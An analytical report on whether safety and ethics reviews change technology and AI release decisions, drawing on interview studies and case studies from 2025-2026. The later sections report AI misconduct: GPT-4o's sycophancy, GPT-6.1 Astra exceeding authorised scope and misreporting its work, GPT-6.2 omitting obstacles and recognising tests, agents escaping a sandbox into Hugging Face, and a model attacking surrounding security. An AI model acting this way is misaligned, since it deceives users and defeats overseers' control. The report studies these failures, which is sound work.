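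The panel can only recommend against a grant, because the funding programme kept the final decision. If the panel thinks a team can't reduce a risk enough, it explains why to the team and informs the funder. After the money is paid out, the panel relies on a yearly check attached to the grant report. According to Stanford HAI (2024), which runs the funding programme, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Nobody has compared the finished projects with similar ones that had no review, which would show whether teams kept their promises.

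### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Drug trials offer a different kind of discipline, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement at all. Researchers who test a heart drug can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other things. If they choose the main result after seeing the data, they can pick whichever one looks best. Suppose that a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single measure. With *k* independent measures, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is

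1 − 0.95^*k*

which comes to about 40% for ten measures. Registration closes this loophole if researchers state their main measure in a public register before the trial and others hold them to it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Registration became standard for such trials around 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later, according to The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015).

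Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the drop from 57% to 8% came from comparing new drugs more often with existing treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo, or from drug companies sponsoring fewer of the trials. Neither change easily accounted for the drop, and neither did publication bias, since researchers had published 88% of the trials (BMJ, 2015). Of the explanations Kaplan and Irvin examined, registration had the strongest association with the trend.

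However, this is another before-and-after comparison, and it covers only 55 trials. Heart treatment had improved a great deal by 2000. Earlier researchers may have found the drugs with large benefits, leaving later researchers to test weaker ideas on patients who were already receiving good care. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these data.

If trial registration had an effect, it didn't require anyone to refuse anything. Researchers could still run the same trial and promote the same idea, but they couldn't later change the outcome they had said they would measure without leaving a record of the change.

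### How close these settings are to a model release

Surgery is the field least like a model release in one important respect, because everyone in the operating room agrees on what should happen. No surgeon wants to leave a sponge inside a patient, so the checklist only has to help people do what they already intend to do. Some of the work before the launch of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, is similar. Staff need to test the right version, switch on the filter and confirm that somebody has read the results, and a checklist could plausibly prevent mistakes in those steps. But colleagues may disagree about whether Larch's skill at biology makes it too dangerous to sell, and some of them will lose money if it does.

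Hospitals also get quick and frequent feedback. An intensive-care unit learns its infection rate every month and can see whether a new rule is helping. If somebody misuses Larch, people may discover the harm long after the launch or never, so even a very good release review could not produce a table like the one from Ontario.

The Michigan units are a closer comparison on authority, because a junior person had to interrupt a senior one. But a doctor who has to start again with clean gloves loses a few minutes, while a safety reviewer who stops Larch might cost the company weeks of sales. The reviewer would therefore need stronger support from senior management.

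Researchers whose ICLR papers were flagged were in much the same position as Larch's developers at their release review. Both groups had already done the expensive work and strongly wanted to release it, but the researchers could send their paper to a different conference. A company can't find another internal review panel as easily, though its leaders can overrule the one they have. Its reviewers also lose leverage in a similar way. Before the launch, they can insist on a promise to improve the filter within three months, but once Larch is on sale, they have no approval left to withhold.

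Stanford's panel had the best timing, but it reviewed academics who wanted grants, and the funder had little to lose by turning one down. At an AI company, the people who pay the reviewers also profit from the launch. A company could come closest to Stanford's arrangement by withholding the computing capacity for training until a review is complete.

Trial registration is closest in form to an if-then commitment, because in both cases somebody states in advance which result will count. But a trial's main measure is usually a single number and the register is public, so outsiders can tell if the measure has been switched. An AI developer typically sets its own threshold, runs many of the tests itself and can revise the policy before the next model.

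## What ethics staff and product managers in technology companies report

Researchers have rarely observed ethics reviews at AI companies directly, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with ethics staff and product managers. Ethics staff say they can usually find and measure a problem, but the product team decides whether to fix it. The team is most likely to fix a problem when a lawyer insists, when the fix also improves the product, or when the problem has become a public crisis. Staff report more influence where a committee must approve a product before launch, but the committees with that power in the interviews were in health care and finance rather than technology.

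### How a concern gets lost

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at large technology companies. Four were machine-learning staff outside the ethics teams. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars about AI ethics. They did not observe product meetings, so their account of what happens inside the companies relies on what people told them.

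Ethics staff and product managers reported a gap between policy and practice, but not much open hostility. Product teams mostly said they were glad to help, then often ran out of time. Many consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, shortly before launch, when there was time for only a few fixes. Ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay, and the manager in charge refused. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes such cases.

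The way companies measure success made it harder for staff to object successfully. An intern at a company whose income depended on keeping users engaged was asked to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw any that was strong enough. The person who objected had to prove the harm, and without proof the product stayed as it was. Engineers also wanted a specific target. When ethics staff recommended tools that compare a model's performance across groups of people, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and ethics staff often had no standard to cite.

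Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on friendly contacts in product teams, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from those contacts. One intern had three bosses in three months. Pressing an objection could also be risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to tell everyone to stop, with no protection if they resented it.

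Suppose an ethics worker finds that Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English. The product manager agrees that this matters and asks how big a gap is acceptable, but nobody knows. Better Spanish data would take two months to collect and the launch is in three weeks, so they agree to return to the problem afterwards. Then a reorganisation moves the manager to another product, and the concern is dropped without anyone having rejected it.

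Interviews can uncover a route like this, which meeting minutes would miss because they would show only that everyone agreed. But interviews are a poor way to measure how often it happens. If one company loses a tenth of its staff's concerns and another loses nine-tenths, an employee of either could tell the same story. Ali and colleagues also told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites accounts of failure. They cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. One ignored recommendation in a whole career would be enough for a "yes", so the 80% doesn't measure how often recommendations are ignored.

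The sample leaves out many people who might have given a different account. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Most of the managers who refused to delay launches are also missing, so we don't know whether they had good reasons. One director outside the ethics teams, who did take part, had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had an AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team.

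### Adopting a practice and changing a product

An ethics team can get everyone to follow a new procedure without changing what the company sells. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) treated the two outcomes separately in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, for which they interviewed 26 people in 2023 who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies.

Participants had made progress with procedures. Some companies required an AI ethics review before release, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. Others had built fairness measures into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product. But many participants had little idea what product teams did with the results. One said of a fairness measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

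Ahlawat and colleagues explain that measuring a problem doesn't interfere with a product team's work, but fixing it may delay the team or make it give up a feature. An applied scientist recalled that for one major launch, the ethics team was told to just do its best, because the product would ship in three months whatever the team found. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

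Legal arguments worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had set up whole teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer because laws required it or soon might.

Ethics staff also presented ethical problems as product defects. Customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts or insults them, so fixing either problem is easy to justify. One participant in the earlier study by Ali and colleagues almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them build something better.

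Crises gave ethics staff more power for a while. During elections, public unrest or a wave of bad publicity, companies let them make changes that product teams would normally have resisted. Some of these changes lasted. One engineer developed a way to tell different types of sensitive content apart during high-risk periods, and it led to a broader project on such content.

A concern that fits none of these arguments has little chance of being addressed, a pattern the researchers call "minimum viable ethics". A product manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to start a project if ignoring the problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results. Small groups of users also lose out because helping them does little for a company's main targets.

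These arguments also make it hard to tell whether the ethics review changed the product. A lawyer might have demanded the same safeguard without the review, or might have acted only because the ethics staff had found the problem. The interviews rarely show which happened.

Some disputes ended in a compromise. One ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product. The product team kept this capability, which it considered a selling point, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. This counts as an added safeguard on the outcome scale. Other fixes were hasty. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke some of its other systems.

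Ahlawat and colleagues adopted Ali and colleagues' way of describing ethics staff, so the two studies support each other less than fully independent studies would. Several participants in the later study had also lost their jobs, which may have made them more critical or freer to speak. The researchers suggest that it would be more informative than further interviews if a company recorded how many of the updates that exceed its limit on a measure of bias go ahead anyway, for example 40 out of 50.

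### Where staff report real influence

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a stronger process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed the product as a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. These participants generally thought the process caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. Other interviewees who had joined a project at the design stage said their suggestions could shape its direction.

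*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science at companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms at their organisation, and five of those boards had binding authority.

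| Sector | Boards described | Boards that could stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 3 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 |
| Technology | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 1 | 0 |

Reviews with binding authority varied widely in speed. One financial organisation could approve low-risk tools almost instantly and took between two weeks and a month to review complex ones. One health organisation needed more than a year for tools that worked with electronic patient records.

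Ten of the 17 interviewees said such oversight needs to fit into existing procedures to succeed, and six said it needs support from senior leaders. Financial organisations already had people who checked models for risk, so reviewing AI extended work they already did. The most common obstacle was the tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 interviewees mentioned. Four organisations gave one person the power to approve algorithms. This made decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but interviewees worried about overwork, gaps in that person's knowledge and conflicts of interest.

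It is harder to say whether the boards made products safer, because almost nobody could define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals. One counted problems it caught before deployment, which comes closer to measuring changed decisions. Another took the absence of public failures as a good sign, though a careless board could also avoid them by luck. Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. That is a reasonable reading of what practitioners told them, but it rests on opinion, and a single technology board without binding authority is weak evidence about the industry.

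### What product managers say about their own power

Ethics staff tend to see product managers as the people who decide, since they control a project's schedule and resources, but product managers often disagree. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States about generative AI. Most saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, and thought the hard ethical decisions belonged to those leaders. Some assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One said he was "just trusting" that colleagues had approved a tool as responsible.

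This suggests that a concern can also get lost when the ethics worker leaves the decision to the product manager, who leaves it to an executive who may never hear about the concern.

The researchers also surveyed 303 people who worked in product management, about half of whom called themselves product managers. Most of the rest worked in product marketing, design or engineering. About 77% said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. Respondents also reported what they had done to use generative AI responsibly.

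| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asked about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Deliberately tried to make the system fail (adversarial testing) | 14.2% |
| None of the listed practices | 19.8% |

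The more common practices tend to be ones a person can carry out alone. Bias tests, audits and adversarial tests usually need a team and a budget. Respondents were more likely to report them if their company offered clear incentives for responsible use. Incentives were not clearly linked to protecting privacy or documenting data and models.

According to the paper, some practices were up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions. That figure is for adversarial testing at companies with a policy on generative AI. It is an odds ratio, like the figures in the study of diversity programmes, so it compares odds rather than percentages. If 2% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 23% did so at companies with one, or about eleven times the share.

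But the survey doesn't show that writing a policy leads people to test. A company that hires a testing team may write a policy at the same time, and Smith and colleagues suggest that both may be part of one strategy. The survey also relied on people's accounts of their own conduct. A large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, and Google funded the research. Most importantly for ethics reviews, the list covered activities, not results, so a respondent could have reported testing a product for bias even if they found plenty and launched it unchanged.

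### Checklists and more formal routines

Many of these interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and companies have changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident or tested for it only after a public complaint. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and routine documentation, which counts towards some employees' performance targets.

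The priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This counts papers rather than companies, and researchers who look for obstacles usually find some. Still, so many research teams would be unlikely to hear the same complaint if it were rare.

In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with practitioners. Deng and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which staff feared that too little time and too few people would turn their reviews into box-ticking. Practitioners in these studies also wanted tools that took less effort and suited their field, since a question that makes sense for a loan system may be useless for a chatbot. Teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work at the time, but by 2024, Madaio and colleagues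 found in another study that data scientists and product managers were rewriting the items and adding them to their existing tools.

Letting a team rewrite the questions can make vague ones answerable, but it also lets the team remove awkward ones. Sanna Ali, who led the 2023 interview study, warned in an interview with Stanford HAI that teams might tick the steps they are willing to take and ignore those that require deeper thought. The staff she interviewed valued a checklist because the answers could alert an expert, who would then talk to the team. They did not expect the checklist to change a product by itself.

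This research includes few of the people who run release reviews at the most advanced AI developers, and no published study appears to have interviewed them as a group. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how these companies decide to use a new model internally than about how they release one to the public. Coverage is also poor outside the West. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues included participants from Asia.

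### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed human experts from many of its reviews. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, a product team could not send an update to billions of users until human assessors approved it.

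Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review.

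Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

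In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported the company's explanation that technology could now handle routine work. By March 2026, Meta was describing a broader programme with AI at its core. The company said in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the programme identifies risks earlier, applies safeguards more consistently and monitors products continuously.

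If that is true, automation has eased two of the problems that ethics staff described. A team can get an answer on the first day of a project instead of in the last week, and the answer doesn't depend on friendships that end when the company reorganises. But the system depends heavily on the information the team provides. A human reviewer might ask about a danger that nobody on the team had thought of, and under the old process the team could not launch until that reviewer was satisfied.

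Both sides have something at stake, since Meta saves money and time by automating reviews and some of the critics were defending their own jobs. How much Meta has lost is also unclear, because there are no public figures on how often the human reviewers changed a product. If they approved nearly everything as submitted, replacing them with a machine that does the same would only reduce costs.

Meta could measure what its automated review misses by giving experienced reviewers a random sample of projects the system approved, without telling them the system's decision, and recording the share they would have stopped or changed. Meta says it already audits the automated decisions, so it may have much of this information.

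## Release decisions in which a review was overruled or a model was held back

Staff in the interview studies mostly spoke anonymously, so nobody can check their accounts against what their companies released. Six decisions between April 2025 and September 2026 are better documented. In three, reviewers approved something harmful or the company overruled their objections. In the other three, a developer restricted, delayed or cancelled a model because of what it could do or how it behaved in tests.

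In these six decisions, companies went ahead when the objection was based on testers' impressions or came from an advisory board, and held back when formal tests gave a worrying result. But each time a developer held a model back, it may also have had other reasons. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to showing that a review changed a launch. Four of the decisions were OpenAI's, and six cases are too few to show how often reviews succeed.

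### Testers who thought an update felt wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

For the review, staff ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding. They also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mainly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, a small group of users tried the update so that OpenAI could measure how they liked it.

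OpenAI released the model because the automated tests looked good and users who tried it were pleased, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the review measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI later said that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

The users' approval was poor evidence in this case. During training, OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it then judged the user trial partly by thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would also get good ratings in the trial, so the trial was unlikely to expose the fault.

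On the outcome scale, the testers' concern led to no change. OpenAI withdrew the update because of what it saw in the two days after the launch, including users' complaints. The company's account is fairly credible on this point, since OpenAI gains little by admitting that it ignored its own experts. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they had doubts about half of all updates, ignoring a vague doubt would be easier to defend.

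The failure led OpenAI to change its rules. Until then, it had used tests of deception mostly to track progress, but it now promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and users liked the model.

### The chatbot rules that Meta's ethicist approved

At Meta, reviewers appear to have approved rules that let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed the rules, which were in an internal document of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. They also let the bots help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had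 approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages about flirting with children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The Decoder reported that Meta later updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

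The document forbade the bots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had thought about where to draw that line, so a failure to read the 200 pages closely is a less likely explanation. Drawing the line there would fit ethical fading if the staff saw only a question of how to word a rule.

Pressure from senior management is another possibility. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* cites a separate Reuters investigation, which found that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious designs seemed boring. That report doesn't establish that his instruction led to these rules.

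We also don't know what the reviewers changed before they signed. An earlier draft may have been worse, in which case the review did some good that outsiders can't see. But the ethicist approved rules that still included the passages about children, and Meta could easily do without those passages, since it removed them within two weeks of hearing from a journalist.

### A unanimous council and ChatGPT's adult mode

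In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the members would advise and the company would remain responsible for its decisions. Some of them had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls, helping it choose which controls to build first and shaping the tone of its messages to families. These changes were useful and required little sacrifice from the company.

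Within hours of that introduction, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The announcement surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, all its members opposed it. They expected users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

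OpenAI asked the council for advice after telling it that the company meant to go ahead anyway. In the accountability experiments, people at that stage had stopped weighing arguments and begun to defend themselves.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch. Later that month it told the Financial Times that it had shelved the feature indefinitely, as Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported. The council had objected in January, but the reported reasons suggest that its objection was not why OpenAI shelved the feature.

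Part of the problem was technical. Engineers struggled to get erotic text from models they had trained to avoid it, and when they added sexual material to the training data, the models also described illegal acts. The age checks also classed about 12% of minors as adults at times. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

The feature also looked like poor business. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. TechSpot points out that investors had also just seen Elon Musk's company xAI get into trouble because its chatbot Grok produced undressed images of real people, including minors.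 OpenAI was moving towards products for businesses at the time and dropped its video generator Sora in the same week.

OpenAI most likely held adult mode back because it proved hard to build safely and didn't seem worth the trouble. The council's opposition was not enough on its own, since OpenAI heard it in January and kept the plan for about two more months. The council may still have contributed, because it had warned about the age checks, and newspaper reports of its members' fears made the feature more embarrassing to launch. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

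### Two models with dangerous hacking skills

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and an executive described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

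Anthropic restricted this release, but it is hard to say that a review caused the restriction. Anthropic may never have planned to offer the model to everyone in April. A company can also gain some prestige from having a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

In August, OpenAI staff who tested GPT-6 Astra could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI announced that it would slow the model's development, expand testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios suggested that OpenAI was the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

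By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was at the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of an operating system.

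OpenAI used the delay to add protections. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and limited the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The result was a delay of some weeks, a partly restricted release and several new safeguards. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much time the review added. They also cannot tell which of the safeguards engineers would have built anyway.

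### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The company hoped for a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model handles without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

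Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported truthfully on what it had done. An agent with both faults might open an account it had no permission to use and then leave that out of its summary.

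Of the six cases, this is the best evidence that a review can change a decision. The company had a launch month in mind but cancelled the launch after specific tests went badly. Cancelling was also awkward, because OpenAI's annual developer event was the next day and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

The reason for the cancellation also matches the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o failure. Before May 2025, OpenAI would probably have recorded a poor result on deception in a progress chart, but sixteen months later such a result helped to stop a release. Too much happened in between to credit the promise alone. Still, outsiders can seldom see so clearly that a company made a mistake, adopted a new rule in response, and then made a decision consistent with it.

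Outsiders still know little about how bad the results were. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision but noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. It is also unclear who first proposed the cancellation, or whether anyone senior argued against it.

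### The same faults in GPT-6.2

OpenAI said that it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the faults. On 26 October, it published a system card for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). The next Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception".

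The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through that card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He reports that OpenAI found the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agents at work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

This is close to one of the two faults behind the September cancellation, because an agent that fails to run a security check and doesn't mention it misleads its user about its work. OpenAI therefore released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse and GPT-6.2 good enough, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard as the wait grew longer. The card's highlights don't settle which explanation is right, because they compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra instead of the cancelled model.

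GPT-6.2 Astra looks better on staying within authorised scope, where results similar to GPT-6 Astra's would mean that OpenAI had undone the decline. Mowshowitz is less reassured, as he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may score similarly in tests but behave worse outside them.

The release also affects how to classify the September decision. GPT-6.1 Astra is a cancellation on the outcome scale. But if GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same base model, the review led to repairs and a delay for customers of between two and a half and seven weeks from the October launch they would otherwise have had.

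### Other reasons to hold back

The table sets out the six cases. The last column lists other possible causes of what the company eventually did.

| Case | Who reviewed it, and with what power | What the company did | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers had doubts before launch but could not block it | Launched, then began to withdraw it three days later | Users' reactions led to the withdrawal |
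| Meta's chatbot rules | Legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist approved them | Used the rules, then removed some passages | A journalist's questions |
| Adult mode | The wellbeing council objected after the announcement and could only advise | Kept the plan, then shelved it | Technical trouble, investors, lawsuits |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic assessed its own model before release | Restricted access | Possibly no plan for a wider release, publicity |
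| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's staff tested it under a framework that required safeguards | Delayed it, added safeguards, limited some features | The Hugging Face incident, government scrutiny |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's staff tested behaviour that the company had promised to treat as launch-blocking | Cancelled it | The same two, plus staff departures and a planned share offering |

The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026, weeks before the Astra delay. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of those on 28 August.

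At least part of Astra's slowdown was therefore a response to an accident. The accident also improved the review, because OpenAI reused the hardest tasks from that hacking test to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. The reviewers might not have thought of this test without the break-in. Ethics staff in the interview studies said that their influence grew during a crisis and then faded, so the July accident may also have given the reviewers more power in August than they would have in a quieter year.

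The effect of government pressure is harder to determine. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. But that same week, officials had briefed selected companies on a new process for evaluating models before release, and a company that expects an outside evaluation has good reason to look for problems beforehand.

OpenAI may have had financial reasons both to release the model and to hold it back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. A dangerous release just before a share sale would be a disaster, but so would a reputation for falling behind. Some people suspect developers of exaggerating danger to attract attention. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expects OpenAI to face that charge too, but answers that investors seemed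 to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI was also losing staff. Its head of ethics left after less than a year, and its head of safety systems and two others who had led related work had also recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If he was right, the review influenced the decision partly because the people who took its results seriously were expensive to replace.

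None of these pressures fully explains why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because they applied to its other models as well. The company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, in the week before the cancellation. The government, the investors and the memory of Hugging Face were much the same on 28 September as a week earlier. The obvious difference is that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on the two evaluations. The comparison is imperfect because Sol and Luna had different abilities, and OpenAI could more easily do without an upgrade to a flagship it had launched 25 days before.

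Days before OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies reached opposite conclusions even though they operated under the same government and had similar plans to sell shares. Their models and test results also differed, so the contrast can't show which company judged better.

### An order from outside

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models came back on 1 July.

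The cause is much clearer here than in the six company decisions. Anthropic had already chosen to offer the models, so we know what it would have done without the order. When a chief executive waits after internal reviewers urge it, we can't tell whether they changed the decision, because the chief executive may have wanted to wait anyway.

The order's effect was clear but not necessarily good. It showed that the government could take a model off the market, but not that these two models were too dangerous to sell or that the 19 days made anyone safer. The order ranks with the Astra delay on the outcome scale, although the Astra delay came with a published list of new safeguards.

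The order also makes companies' later decisions harder to interpret. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government early access to new models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. By August, OpenAI's leaders knew that officials could withdraw a model if they disliked it. An internal reviewer who argued for a delay could cite what had happened to Anthropic, much as the ethics staff in the interviews relied on the company's lawyers.

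### What the review of GPT-6 Astra missed

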